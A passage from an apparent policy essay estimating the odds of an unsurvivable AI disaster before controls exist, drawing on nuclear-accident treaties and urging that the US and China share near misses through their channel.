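If survivable AI disasters are nine times as likely as unsurvivable ones and always lead to effective controls, the probability of an unsurvivable disaster occurring before those controls exist is 10%. But of the three major reactor accidents, only Chernobyl quickly led to binding treaties. If *r*, the share of survivable AI disasters that lead to effective controls, were also one in three, the probability would be 25%. The kind of preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend might double *r* to two in three, reducing the probability to about 14%. Even perfect preparation could not reduce it below 10%, because the first disaster might be unsurvivable.

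The real chances are unknown and probably change over time. AI systems might also improve so quickly that the five months it took to agree the Chernobyl conventions would be too long. The formula still shows why warnings matter as well as preparation. If governments shared near misses and treated them as seriously as disasters, they would have more opportunities to act before an irreversible disaster. The nuclear convention does not require governments to report near misses, because a near miss releases nothing that could cross a border. American and Chinese officials have not yet settled what their channel will cover, so they could still include near misses.
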